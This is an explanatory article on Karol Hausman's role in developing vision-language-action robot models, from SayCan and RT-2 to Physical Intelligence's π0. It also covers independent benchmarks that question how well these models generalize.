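# Karol Hausman's influence on vision-language-action models, and their critics

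## What did Hausman help build, from SayCan to π0?

Karol Hausman is a roboticist and the chief executive of Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose models to control robots. He grew up in Poland. According to The Generalist's interview notes, a lecture by the roboticist Sergey Levine convinced him to drop his PhD topic and take up deep learning. He then studied robot learning at Google Brain and Stanford University alongside Levine and Chelsea Finn. In 2024 the three and several others founded Physical Intelligence, which has since raised more than $1 billion.

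Hausman is best known for his part in the work that led to vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA model starts as a vision-language model (VLM), which learns from images and text and answers in text. Engineers train the VLM further to turn camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", into robot movements. The resulting model serves as the robot's policy, the function that chooses the next action from what the robot observes. Large teams built all the systems described below, and Hausman was one of many authors.

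### The shortage of robot data

Most of these systems rely on imitation learning, in which people steer a robot by remote control (teleoperation), record what it does, and train a policy to copy the recordings. Collecting the recordings is slow. Google needed 13 robots and 17 months to record the roughly 130,000 demonstrations used to train two of the models below. Language models learn from text and pictures already on the web, but *π0* (2024), Physical Intelligence's announcement of its first model, points out that no comparable store of robot data exists.

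In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode from late 2025, Hausman described how the field arrived at this problem. He said engineers first tried to write rules by hand and found the world too complex. They then trained separate modules for perception, planning and control, but the fixed interfaces between them kept failing. Training one network from camera pixels straight to actions removed the interfaces, but it needed a lot of data and often failed at tasks that required common sense. A robot cannot experience everything firsthand, so the remaining option was to borrow knowledge from the internet.

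### SayCan: a language model picks the skill

The first attempt kept the language model and the robot's controllers separate. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) observed that a language model has no information about the robot or the room, so it may respond to a spilled drink by suggesting a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have. Their system, SayCan, therefore limits the language model to a fixed list of skills, each with a short label such as "find a sponge" and a policy that can carry it out. SayCan reads off the probability that the model assigns to each label as the next step, rather than letting it write a plan freely.

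A learned value function supplies another number for every skill: the chance that the skill will succeed from the current state. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Write *i* for the instruction, *s* for the current state, ℓ for a skill's label and *c* for the event that the skill succeeds. Then

p(progress | i, s, ℓ) ∝ p(c | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i)

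The product follows from assuming that a skill advances the instruction with probability p(ℓ | i) if it succeeds and not at all if it fails. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product.

Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while an apple is in front of the robot and the sponge is out of sight. The numbers here are invented:

| Skill | Language model | Value function | Product |
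|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |

On its own, the language model would have the robot grasp a sponge that is not there. The product of the two scores is higher for looking for one. Once the robot has found a sponge, SayCan adds that step to the prompt and scores every skill again, and picking up the sponge now has a high value. For this request, the real robot planned to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the user and stop.

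Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions and had three people judge each attempt. In a mock kitchen, where the robots had learned their skills, it chose a correct plan 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, it did so 81% and 60% of the time, so most of the loss came from the skills and little from the planning. Without the value function, correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. An imitation-learned policy given whole instructions, with no language model to break them up, completed none. Hausman co-led the project and worked on the method and the manipulation policies. Brian Ichter, later another co-founder of Physical Intelligence, initiated and led work on the algorithm.

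In a thread reposted on Upcarta, Hausman argued that robot policies built on language models will get better as the language models do. He called his argument "bitter lesson 2.0", after a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton held that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Hausman's version concerns foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. SayCan offers some support. When the team replaced a language model called FLAN with the larger PaLM and left the robot's skills unchanged, the share of correct plans rose from 70% to 84% and the share of completed tasks from 61% to 74%. Size alone mattered less, since versions of PaLM with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) performed similarly on a separate set of planning problems.

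### RT-1 and PaLM-E: better skills and a planner with images

SayCan's skills failed too often, and its language model received only text. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) addressed the first problem with a single small network of 35 million parameters. The network takes six recent camera images and an instruction, and outputs an action for the arm and the wheeled base three times a second. Each part of the action, such as movement along one axis, has its possible range divided into 256 bins, and the network predicts a bin number much as a language model predicts a word. Trained on the 130,000 demonstrations, RT-1 succeeded on 97% of trials with instructions drawn from the more than 700 in its training set.

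*PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) added the missing images to the language model's prompt by converting them into vectors of the same kind that the model uses for words. Its largest version had 562 billion parameters. PaLM-E could plan from the scene in front of the robot, but its output was still text, and separate policies had to carry out each step.

### RT-2: actions as text

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) removed that division and introduced the term "vision-language-action model". They fine-tuned two existing VLMs, a 12-billion-parameter PaLM-E and PaLI-X, by training them further on more specific data. The prompt was a question, "what action should the robot take to" perform some task, and the answer was a row of integers. Because the VLMs already produced text tokens (the units in which they read and write), the team could reuse 256 of them as bin numbers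 without adding new parts to the network.

The newsletter Understanding AI gives an example of such an answer: "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". It interprets the numbers as a position for the gripper to move to. The definition in the RT-2 paper is different: they are displacements, changes from where the gripper is now. In order, they mean:

- 1 is the flag for ending the task. In the paper's examples a 1 accompanies ordinary movements, so it presumably means "carry on".
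- 128, 91 and 241 are the shifts along the x, y and z axes.
- 5, 101 and 127 are the rotations about those axes.
- 217 is how far the gripper extends.

If the movement bins ran from −10 to +10 centimetres (an invented range), 128 would mean almost no movement along x, 91 would mean about 3 centimetres in the negative y direction, and 241 would mean about 9 centimetres in the positive z direction. The robot makes the move, the camera takes a new picture, and the model answers the same question again.

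The robot data were the RT-1 demonstrations. During fine-tuning, the team mixed them with the web images and text from the VLMs' original training to keep the models from forgetting what they had learned. Hausman worked on the network architecture and was one of twelve people listed under leadership.

Over about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1 on familiar instructions. Its two main versions succeeded 91% and 93% of the time, against 92% for RT-1. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, both versions averaged 62%, against 32% for RT-1. RT-2 was also hundreds of times larger, but size alone cannot account for the difference. The web training mattered, since a 5-billion-parameter version that started without the VLM's weights did very poorly.

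RT-2's best-known demonstration required knowledge that the robot recordings could not have supplied. The robot had to move a can of Coca-Cola to a photograph of the celebrity named in the instruction, choosing among Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Snoop Dogg. The PaLI-X version of RT-2 succeeded 53% of the time, the PaLM-E version 33% and RT-1 20%. With five trials per celebrity, those rates amount to 8, 5 and 3 successes out of 15. A robot that always delivered the can to a randomly chosen photograph would average 5 successes and would reach 8 or more about 9% of the time, so the celebrity test is weak evidence by itself. The results on instructions about symbols, such as moving the can next to the number 3, are stronger evidence. On those, the PaLI-X version succeeded 82% of the time, the PaLM-E version 36% and RT-1 16%.

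Hausman told Understanding AI in March 2026 that the Taylor Swift demonstration was when it "clicked" for the team that internet knowledge could guide robot motion. Later in the interview he called it "totally unimpressive" as a display of what robots can do. Both judgments fit the results. Brohan and colleagues wrote that web training gave the robot no new motions, only new ways to apply the ones in its recordings. RT-2 did badly at folding towels, using tools and grasping objects by the handle. It was also slow, which made its movements jerky. The 55-billion-parameter version ran in a data centre and produced one to three actions a second, and the 5-billion-parameter version produced about five.

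The result persuaded Hausman that the approach could work and that Google was the wrong place to pursue it. He said general robot control "can't be solved as priority number 20 in another organization". He founded Physical Intelligence with four other members of the RT-2 team and two people from outside Google, and they looked for investors who would accept a research company with no early revenue.

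### π0: fast, continuous actions

The company's first model, *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), came out in October 2024. It kept RT-2's central idea of building the policy from a VLM but changed how the policy produces actions. Hausman's listed contributions were to the robot software and the writing.

The VLM is PaliGemma, an open model with 3 billion parameters, which processes images and words. A smaller set of weights, the "action expert", has 300 million parameters and processes the robot's joint angles and actions. The two sets exchange information only in the attention layers, where each token can draw on others. The expert has to run several times for every prediction, so its small size saves time.

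π0 predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions produced all at once, here 50 of them. On most of the robots, the controller executes 25 actions over half a second and then requests a new chunk. The robot thus receives 50 commands a second, although the model processes new camera images only twice a second, less often than the smaller RT-2 did. The smoothness comes from the chunks. The price is that the robot cannot react to anything that happens within that half second.

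The numbers in a chunk are continuous, without bins, and π0 produces them by flow matching, a method in which a model learns to move random noise step by step towards a valid output. Training starts with a recorded chunk *A* and random noise ε of the same size. The program picks a time τ between 0 and 1 and blends the two:

x(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded chunk. In between it travels in a straight line at the constant velocity A − ε. The network *v* receives the blend, the time and the observation *o* (images, instruction and joint angles), and learns to output that velocity by minimising the squared error

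‖v(x(τ), o) − (A − ε)‖²

On the robot there is no recorded chunk to aim for. The program draws fresh noise and follows the network's output in ten steps of size δ = 0.1:

x(τ + δ) = x(τ) + δ · v(x(τ), o)

Black and colleagues write the training target as ε − A. With their update step, that sign would move the noise away from the recorded action, so the formula above uses A − ε.

If a chunk has a single number, with a recorded action of 0.8 and noise of −0.4, the target velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. A quarter of the way from noise to action, the blend is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. If the network has learned the velocity correctly, each of the ten steps adds 0.12, which takes the value from −0.4 to 0.8, whereas a velocity with the opposite sign would take it to −1.6.

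Flow matching takes more work than predicting the action directly, but it helps when people solve a task in different ways. If half of the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts the average will hit the cup. With flow matching, some noise samples lead to a reach on the left and others to a reach on the right.

*FAST* (2025) still uses tokens, compressing whole action chunks into a few of them. This makes training much more efficient than with diffusion-style models such as π0, but each prediction takes longer.

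Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of its own demonstrations, covering 68 broadly defined tasks and seven robot configurations, and added public datasets that made up 9.1% of the training mixture. A single model had to control several embodiments, meaning robot bodies with different arms, joints and grippers. For difficult tasks, the team then fine-tuned the model on 5 to more than 100 hours of carefully selected demonstrations. The large mixed dataset includes a lot of clumsy work, but it also shows many recoveries from mistakes. Clean demonstrations contain few mistakes, so they teach the model little about recovering from them.

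The amount of robot data used in training qualifies the "bitter lesson 2.0". π0 uses a far smaller VLM than the largest RT-2, partly because a small one runs fast enough for real-time control. In late 2025 Hausman's colleague Tobi Springenberg told Sequoia Capital's hosts that the company's training data were mostly robot recordings. The models still started from internet knowledge, but much of the progress now depended on collecting robot data.

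Before any task-specific fine-tuning, the team compared π0 on five tasks with two openly released models. One was OpenVLA, a VLA model with 7 billion parameters, and the other was Octo, a 93-million-parameter policy with no VLM. They also built π0-small, a 470-million-parameter version that does not start from a VLM. Physical Intelligence published these average scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | π0 | π0-small | OpenVLA | Octo |
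|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a table, easy | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Clearing a table, hard | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Folding a shirt | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Bagging groceries | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Taking toast from a toaster | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these scores measure task progress (the average share of a task's steps completed) rather than success rate (the share of trials completed in full). Only shirt folding was scored as pass or fail. Each score is an average of ten trials on tasks in π0's training data.

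OpenVLA scored its zeros after Black and colleagues retrained it on their own data, which suited it badly because it cannot produce action chunks or control a robot at high frequency. They also trained it for 160,000 steps, compared with 700,000 for the full π0. A version of OpenVLA trained only on data from one type of arm reached 0.34 on the easy table. To check the effect of training time, the team stopped a copy of π0 at 160,000 steps, and it still beat every rival. The comparison therefore shows that π0's design suited fast, dexterous work far better, but not how much of the advantage came from action chunks and how much from flow matching, since OpenVLA had neither. The gap between π0 and π0-small is also hard to interpret, because π0-small is both smaller and without a VLM.

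After fine-tuning, π0 could take crumpled clothes from a bin and fold them, assemble cardboard boxes and pack eggs into a carton, whereas RT-2 could not fold a towel. These tasks took π0 between 5 and 20 minutes. It averaged more than half the maximum score on each of them, and training on the large mixed dataset first helped most on the hardest. The advantage was less consistent on simpler new tasks. With one hour of demonstrations, π0 clearly beat older methods at putting a plastic container in a microwave, but with five hours it did about as well as they did. Black and colleagues acknowledged that some tasks still did not work reliably, and that they could not predict how much or what kind of data a task would need for near-perfect performance.

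## How did the design spread, and how much of that traces to Hausman?

Physical Intelligence recorded the 10,000 hours of demonstrations used to train π0 on its own robots, which few university labs could afford. Many labs had smaller sets of recordings, though, and 34 of them had pooled theirs in 2023, while Hausman was still at Google.

### Pooled robot data

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 existing datasets into one public collection of more than a million recordings. It covers 22 types of robot, from single arms to four-legged robots, and 527 skills, most of them variations on picking something up and putting it down.

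The team did little to standardize the data across robots. For each dataset they chose one camera view and wrote every action as seven numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening, scaled to that dataset's range. They did not align the coordinate frames, and some datasets recorded positions while others recorded velocities. The same seven numbers could therefore make two robots move quite differently, and a model presumably had to use the image to identify which robot it was controlling.

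To test whether recordings from one robot help another, the team retrained RT-1 and RT-2 on data from nine robot arms. They ran 3,600 trials of the new models, RT-1-X and RT-2-X, on six robots. On five small datasets, RT-1-X had an average success rate 50% higher than that of RT-1 trained on each dataset alone. Both use the same network, so the gain came from the extra data. On Google's own large dataset, training on the mixture lowered the success rate from 92% for the original RT-1 to 73% for RT-1-X. RT-2-X, with 55 billion parameters, reached 91%, which suggests that RT-1's network was too small to absorb so much varied data.

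The most telling trials used skills that nobody had recorded on Google's robot. They appeared only in Bridge, a dataset from a different arm called the WidowX. The success rates were:

| Model | Skills recorded only on the WidowX | Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2, Google robot data only | 27.3% | 62% |
| RT-2-X, nine robots | 75.8% | 61% |
| RT-2-X, without Bridge | 42.8% | 54% |

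Training on data from other robots nearly tripled the success rate on skills borrowed from those robots, and about two thirds of that gain disappeared when the team left out the Bridge dataset. The added data did not improve performance with unfamiliar objects or in unfamiliar rooms.

RT-2's central idea, starting from a VLM's weights, also helped on the new data. A 5-billion-parameter RT-2-X built this way succeeded on 48.7% of the borrowed skills, while the same network trained from scratch succeeded on none. However, O'Neill and colleagues tested only robots that were in the training data, so their results do not show that a policy can control a new one.

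### OpenVLA: RT-2's recipe in the open

Google did not release RT-2's weights. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), poor reproducibility was a major barrier for the field until OpenVLA appeared in June 2024. *OpenVLA* (2024) trained its model on 970,000 of the pooled demonstrations and replaced Google's VLMs with Prismatic, an open VLM built on Meta's language model Llama 2.

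OpenVLA kept RT-2's action format, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains. The format divides each dimension of movement into 256 bins, and OpenVLA represents the bins with the 256 least-used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. The bins cover the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training actions, so a few extreme movements don't widen them. For example, if nearly all recorded movements along one axis stay within 2 centimetres in either direction but a few reach 10, bins across the full range would be about 0.8 millimetres wide, compared with about 0.16 millimetres across the narrower range.

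The 2026 review rates OpenVLA as equal to RT-2-X, which has about eight times as many parameters. OpenVLA is also the clearest descendant of RT-2, since it copies RT-2's action format and was trained on data that several RT-2 authors helped assemble. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes OpenVLA as the base of numerous later models.

One of these, OpenVLA-OFT, dropped the action tokens that came from RT-2. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaced the layer that outputs them with a small four-layer network that outputs continuous numbers, and had the model predict action chunks. π0 had combined continuous outputs with action chunks a few months earlier, but it generated its chunks by flow matching.

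### The release of π0 and the spread of action chunks

In February 2025 Physical Intelligence released π0's code and weights as openpi, and added π0.5, the next model, later that year. Other groups could then fine-tune these models on their own robots without first collecting thousands of hours of data.

Some groups borrowed the method and trained their own weights. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) adds a network that generates actions by flow matching, "like π0", to Qwen3-VL, an open VLM with 4 billion parameters. The first stage of training used only the Open X-Embodiment data, so the model combines π0's way of producing actions with the dataset that developed around RT-2. The paper also notes that VLA models now commonly generate actions by diffusion or flow matching, and that most use VLMs of 2 to 4 billion parameters, about the size of π0's.

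Companies adopted the combination too. Hugging Face's SmolVLA and NVIDIA's GR00T N1, both from 2025, pair a VLM with a flow-matching network that produces action chunks. Not every such design comes from π0, though. Octo, which π0 beat in the comparison above, already generated its actions by diffusion and had learned from 800,000 Open X-Embodiment recordings. A company that uses diffusion today may have taken the idea from Octo or from the earlier work that Octo drew on.

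### Gemini Robotics and GR00T

Google kept developing RT-2's approach after Hausman left. Google DeepMind (2025) built the first Gemini Robotics by adding physical actions to Gemini 2.0 as a new kind of output, much as Brohan and colleagues had done with PaLI-X and PaLM-E. A companion model, Gemini Robotics-ER, reasons about space and can work with a roboticist's control programs. Version 1.5 followed in September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) described it as thinking before it acts, whereas earlier VLA models had gone straight from instruction to movement. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced version 2, which added control of a robot's whole body.

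The newest version is Gemini Robotics 2.5, released to Google's robotics partners on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable VLA model. The main result comes from a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. The ER model kept track of the workflow and the VLA model moved the arms and hands, a division of labour that resembles the one in SayCan.

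The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. In laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, including tying bows and pipetting liquids, success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline. These gains are presumably relative, so a 100% gain could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%.

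NVIDIA has moved further from the original design. It presented GR00T 2 on 9 November 2026 at the Conference on Robot Learning in Texas, and *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) lists world action models among the company's new open technologies. A world action model predicts future video frames together with the robot's actions. GR00T 2 still generates actions by diffusion, but predicting frames as well lets it learn from videos that contain no robot commands, such as one of a person inserting a plug. A standard VLA model cannot learn actions directly from such a video.

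According to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), NVIDIA trained GR00T 2 on about 403,000 hours of first-person human video and only 23,500 hours of teleoperated robot recordings. In a controlled comparison, increasing the amount of human video raised average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%.

NVIDIA also tried the model on 50 tasks that the robot had never performed. It succeeded on 40% of attempts zero-shot and on 95% after five demonstrations of each task, which took less than three minutes to record. π0 needed at least 5 hours of demonstrations for its difficult tasks, although those were probably much harder than NVIDIA's average task. NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours of the human video and planned to release the model's weights in December 2026.

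### People who carried the approach

Hausman's four co-founders from the RT-2 team were Chelsea Finn, Brian Ichter, Sergey Levine and Quan Vuong. Others followed, including Danny Driess, first author of the PaLM-E paper, and Noah Brown, who had worked on SayCan, RT-1 and RT-2. Both appear in the partial author list for π0.5 on dblp's bibliography page, *Karol Hausman*. Much of the experience behind the Google models therefore moved to one company.

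Some of the team stayed at Google, including Carolina Parada, who co-wrote the SayCan and RT-1 papers and announced the two newest Gemini Robotics models. NVIDIA's Jim Fan, who presented GR00T 2, co-wrote *Open X-Embodiment*.

There is little evidence of a line of Hausman's students. He was an adjunct professor at Stanford and co-taught CS 224R, a course on deep reinforcement learning, but his website names no students or interns. It does recommend work by Kaylee Burns, who wrote two of the listed papers with him. Archit Sharma wrote four with him. Both were members of Stanford's IRIS lab, which Finn leads, and IRIS Lab's *Lab Members* lists Burns as now at Waymo and Sharma at Google DeepMind. Their papers with Hausman do not show that he supervised them or that they took VLA methods to their new jobs.

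OpenVLA and π0 also share several authors, but that does not by itself show that one is a product of the other. Hausman had been chief executive of Physical Intelligence since March 2024, according to The Org's *Karol Hausman*. When OpenVLA came out that June, the company was already working on its own models. OpenVLA's action format shows the influence of RT-2, whatever other jobs its authors held then or later.

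### How much credit belongs to Hausman?

Much of what made these systems work came from people outside the robot teams. SayCan relied on PaLM, RT-2 on PaLI-X and PaLM-E, and π0 on PaliGemma, all of them Google models. Yaron Lipman and colleagues introduced flow matching in 2022 as a general method for generating data such as images.

Robotics researchers had also worked out the main ideas behind π0's smooth movements before the company existed. In 2023 Tony Zhao, Vikash Kumar, Levine and Finn showed that a policy predicting action chunks could handle delicate two-armed tasks. The same year, Cheng Chi and colleagues published Diffusion Policy, which generates a sequence of actions by removing noise step by step. Hausman was not an author of either paper. π0's contribution was to join these methods to a VLM and train the result on far more robot data.

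Hausman is one of six people listed as authors on SayCan, RT-1, PaLM-E, RT-2 and *Open X-Embodiment*. The others are Yevgen Chebotar, Ichter, Levine, Vincent Vanhoucke and Fei Xia. All six therefore took part in every stage at Google, and two of the others founded the company with Hausman. The order of names doesn't show who contributed most, because most of the author lists are alphabetical. *Open X-Embodiment*, which Hausman called his biggest collaboration so far, has more than 170 authors.

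The contribution statements described earlier are better evidence, and they credit Hausman with helping to lead both SayCan and RT-2. The Org also lists him as robot manipulation lead at Google Brain, which is consistent with a leading role but is weak evidence of who made which decision. None of these sources credits a central technique to him alone.

Hausman's clearest individual contribution was leaving Google to build a company around this approach, though he had six co-founders. That decision led to π0 and openpi, and to the models others have built on them. The case that VLA models would have stalled without him is weaker. Google kept developing them after he left, and OpenVLA's developers reproduced the recipe with an open VLM and public data. Founding the company probably did more to spread π0's particular design and make working weights available to others than to keep the basic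 idea alive.

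## Do VLA models generalize, or repeat their training?

The release of OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 let outside researchers check whether the models had learned skills or memorized recordings. Their results look much worse than the developers' own, partly because the two groups tested different things. "Generalization" covers at least four abilities:

- handling new objects and scenes, such as a kitchen the robot has never entered
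- following new instructions, such as a request for a different object in a familiar scene
- using a skill on a new embodiment, a robot that has no recordings of that skill
- carrying out a new task that nobody has demonstrated

Most of the outside tests concern objects, scenes and instructions. Physical Intelligence's boldest claims concern embodiments and tasks.

### Why near-perfect LIBERO scores mislead

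Developers often compare VLA models on LIBERO, a 2023 collection of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. They usually fine-tune a model on LIBERO's demonstrations, give it instructions such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and count the successes. Many models now succeed more than 95% of the time.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the LIBERO benchmark tests models on the same tasks they were trained on. The instruction, objects, background and goal stay the same, and only the starting positions shift, by amounts that are hard to see. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) report in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* that LIBERO places each object within a region 2 to 5 centimetres wide. A robot that replays a memorized movement can often pass such a test.

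In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, changing one feature of the tasks at a time. These are the success rates, in per cent, for four of the models. π0-FAST is the version of π0 that outputs compressed action tokens.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
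| Arm's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 |

Moving the camera or the arm reduced performance the most. A camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the hand. Without one, OpenVLA-OFT's score fell to 16.8% when the main camera was moved.

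For most models, rewording the instruction did less harm than other changes, and Fei and colleagues found evidence that this was because the models made little use of the instruction. If a scene contains alphabet soup and tomato sauce, and the demonstrations always pick up the soup, a robot that has only learned to reach for the soup will still succeed when a request for it is reworded. The team therefore left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed on the suite of object-picking tasks, although it dropped considerably on longer ones. When the team asked for the tomato sauce instead, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to pick up the soup anyway.

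π0 ignores language less. It lost 33 percentage points when the wording changed, so the words must have had some effect on its actions.

Zhou and colleagues saw similar behaviour in OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. When they replaced the salad dressing with a can of soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm grasped at the dressing's usual place. The instruction "xxx" produced nearly the same movement as the real one. In another test, the robot could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it failed when given both tasks in one instruction.

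When objects were moved to new positions, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero on one suite of tasks, and π0.5 scored 38%. π0 kept a 70% success rate in the layout test of *LIBERO-Plus*, but that test combined moved targets with added clutter, which hardly affected π0. How far the objects move also matters. In *LIBERO-PRO*, π0 failed completely only once the object had moved beyond a certain distance, and π0.5 tolerated about twice that distance.

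### Does the robot fail to grasp, or grasp the wrong thing?

Emukpere and colleagues tried to separate physical skill from instruction following. Their simulated robot faces five objects and has to grasp the one named. They trained models on scenes with increasingly varied placements and recorded whether the arm grasped the right object, whether it grasped anything at all, and whether it ended within 5 centimetres of the right object. Each row gives percentages from 100 trials:

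| Model | Area in which each object can appear | Right object | Any object | Ended near the right object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4 × 6 cm | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 8 × 12 cm | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| SmolVLA | 12 × 16 cm | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | whole table, 35 × 50 cm | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| π0.5 | 12 × 16 cm | 10 | 11 | 60 |
| π0.5 | whole table, 35 × 50 cm | 6 | 15 | 16 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives SmolVLA 42% and 48% in the two middle settings.)

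Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the models keep their grasping skill but lose track of which object to grasp, but their results support only part of this. In the 12 × 16 centimetre setting, SmolVLA always ended near the right object but grasped nothing half the time, so its main problem was imprecise grasping. With objects anywhere on the table, π0.5 ended near the right one in 16% of trials, compared with about 20% expected from choosing an object at random. It also rarely grasped anything, so both abilities had broken down.

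A further test gives clearer evidence of memorized positions. The team divided the table into five small regions. The training data included every object and every region, but each object appeared in only three regions. SmolVLA grasped the right object in 44% of trials when that object was in one of its three training regions. When the object was in one of the other two, SmolVLA never grasped it, though it still grasped something in 31% of those trials.

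More data of the same kind didn't solve the problem. SmolVLA did no better with 100,000 demonstrations of fully random placement than with 10,000, and π0.5 improved only slightly.

### A broader test, and the limits of simulation

*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with fewer tasks than *LIBERO-Plus* but more than three times as many objects. It tested 12 models on six abilities, including spatial reasoning and combining familiar elements. Without training on the benchmark's own tasks, the models averaged 22.3%. They averaged 32.9% on tasks similar to their training and 7.2% on less familiar ones. Nine of the 12 scored zero on unfamiliar combinations. SimpleVLA-RL, which had reached 99.1% on LIBERO, scored 8.0%.

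Low scores even on the more familiar tasks suggest that part of the difficulty came from moving to a different benchmark. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on extra demonstrations aimed at its weaknesses, its zero-shot score on scenarios kept out of that training rose by 72.4 points, so it must have started below 28. The model's design could evidently support the missing abilities once the training data covered them.

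All of these tests are simulated, and simulated images differ from the camera images that models such as π0 mainly learned from. Many of the tests also use models that have been fine-tuned on a small, repetitive dataset. If a scene always comes with the same task, a model can learn that task while ignoring the instruction, so fine-tuning may remove abilities the original model had. The LIBERO tests are good evidence that a common way of adapting VLA models produces brittle policies, but weaker evidence about what the same models can do after more varied training.

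### Blind comparisons on real robots

Real robots are harder to test fairly, because laboratories cannot reproduce each other's lighting, tables and objects exactly. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing policies in pairs. A central server picks two policies at random and hides their names. An evaluator sets up any scene, writes any instruction, and runs both policies from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice.

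To turn these choices into a ranking, the team had to allow for the difficulty of the tasks. In their model, a policy's chance of solving a task is

q = σ(θ + ψ − τ)

where θ is the policy's general ability, ψ is an adjustment for that kind of task, τ is the task's difficulty, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Policy A beats policy B if A solves the task and B does not, which has probability q_A × (1 − q_B). If A solves a task 80% of the time and B 50%, A wins outright in 40% of comparisons and B in 10%. If both almost always fail, hardly any comparison separates them. The algorithm estimates all these quantities from the evaluators' choices.

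Evaluators at seven universities, including Pennsylvania, Montreal and Yonsei, made 612 comparisons, each between two policies. They also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 trials in total. All the policies controlled the same type of robot arm, and their training included DROID, a large public dataset recorded with that arm in many places.

The strongest policy was π0-FAST-DROID, a version of π0-FAST fine-tuned on DROID. It beat the version of π0 that generates actions by flow matching, mainly because policies with FAST tokens followed instructions more precisely. The flow-matching policies did well at continuous movements such as sliding and wiping.

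Atreya and colleagues used a language model to summarize the evaluators' comments on each policy. According to the summary, π0-FAST-DROID was good at picking up and placing ordinary objects, retried after missed grasps and coped with moderate clutter. It was bad at using tools and at opening and closing things. It often froze after an error, sometimes failed to let go of objects, and moved even when told to do "absolutely nothing".

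The policies handled varied camera angles, lighting and backgrounds fairly well, whereas π0's performance collapsed when Fei and colleagues moved the camera. This contrast fits the idea that narrow fine-tuning caused much of the brittleness in LIBERO, but it doesn't prove it, because the robot and the policies' training also differed.

RoboArena is not fully independent of Physical Intelligence. Karl Pertsch, one of its three core contributors, and Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, who advised the project, also co-wrote the π0.5 and π0.7 papers. Blind testing at several universities makes it hard for anyone to favour a particular policy. The choice of entrants is a bigger limitation, because all seven policies started from π0 models or from PaliGemma, the VLM inside π0. π0-FAST-DROID's win therefore doesn't show how it would compare with a Google or NVIDIA model.

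### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence designed π0.5 to work in homes outside its training data. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues report training the model on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. These recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots, web images and text, and descriptions of the steps within longer tasks. Given an instruction like "clean the bedroom", the model first writes the next step, such as "pick up the pillow", and then generates the movements for it.

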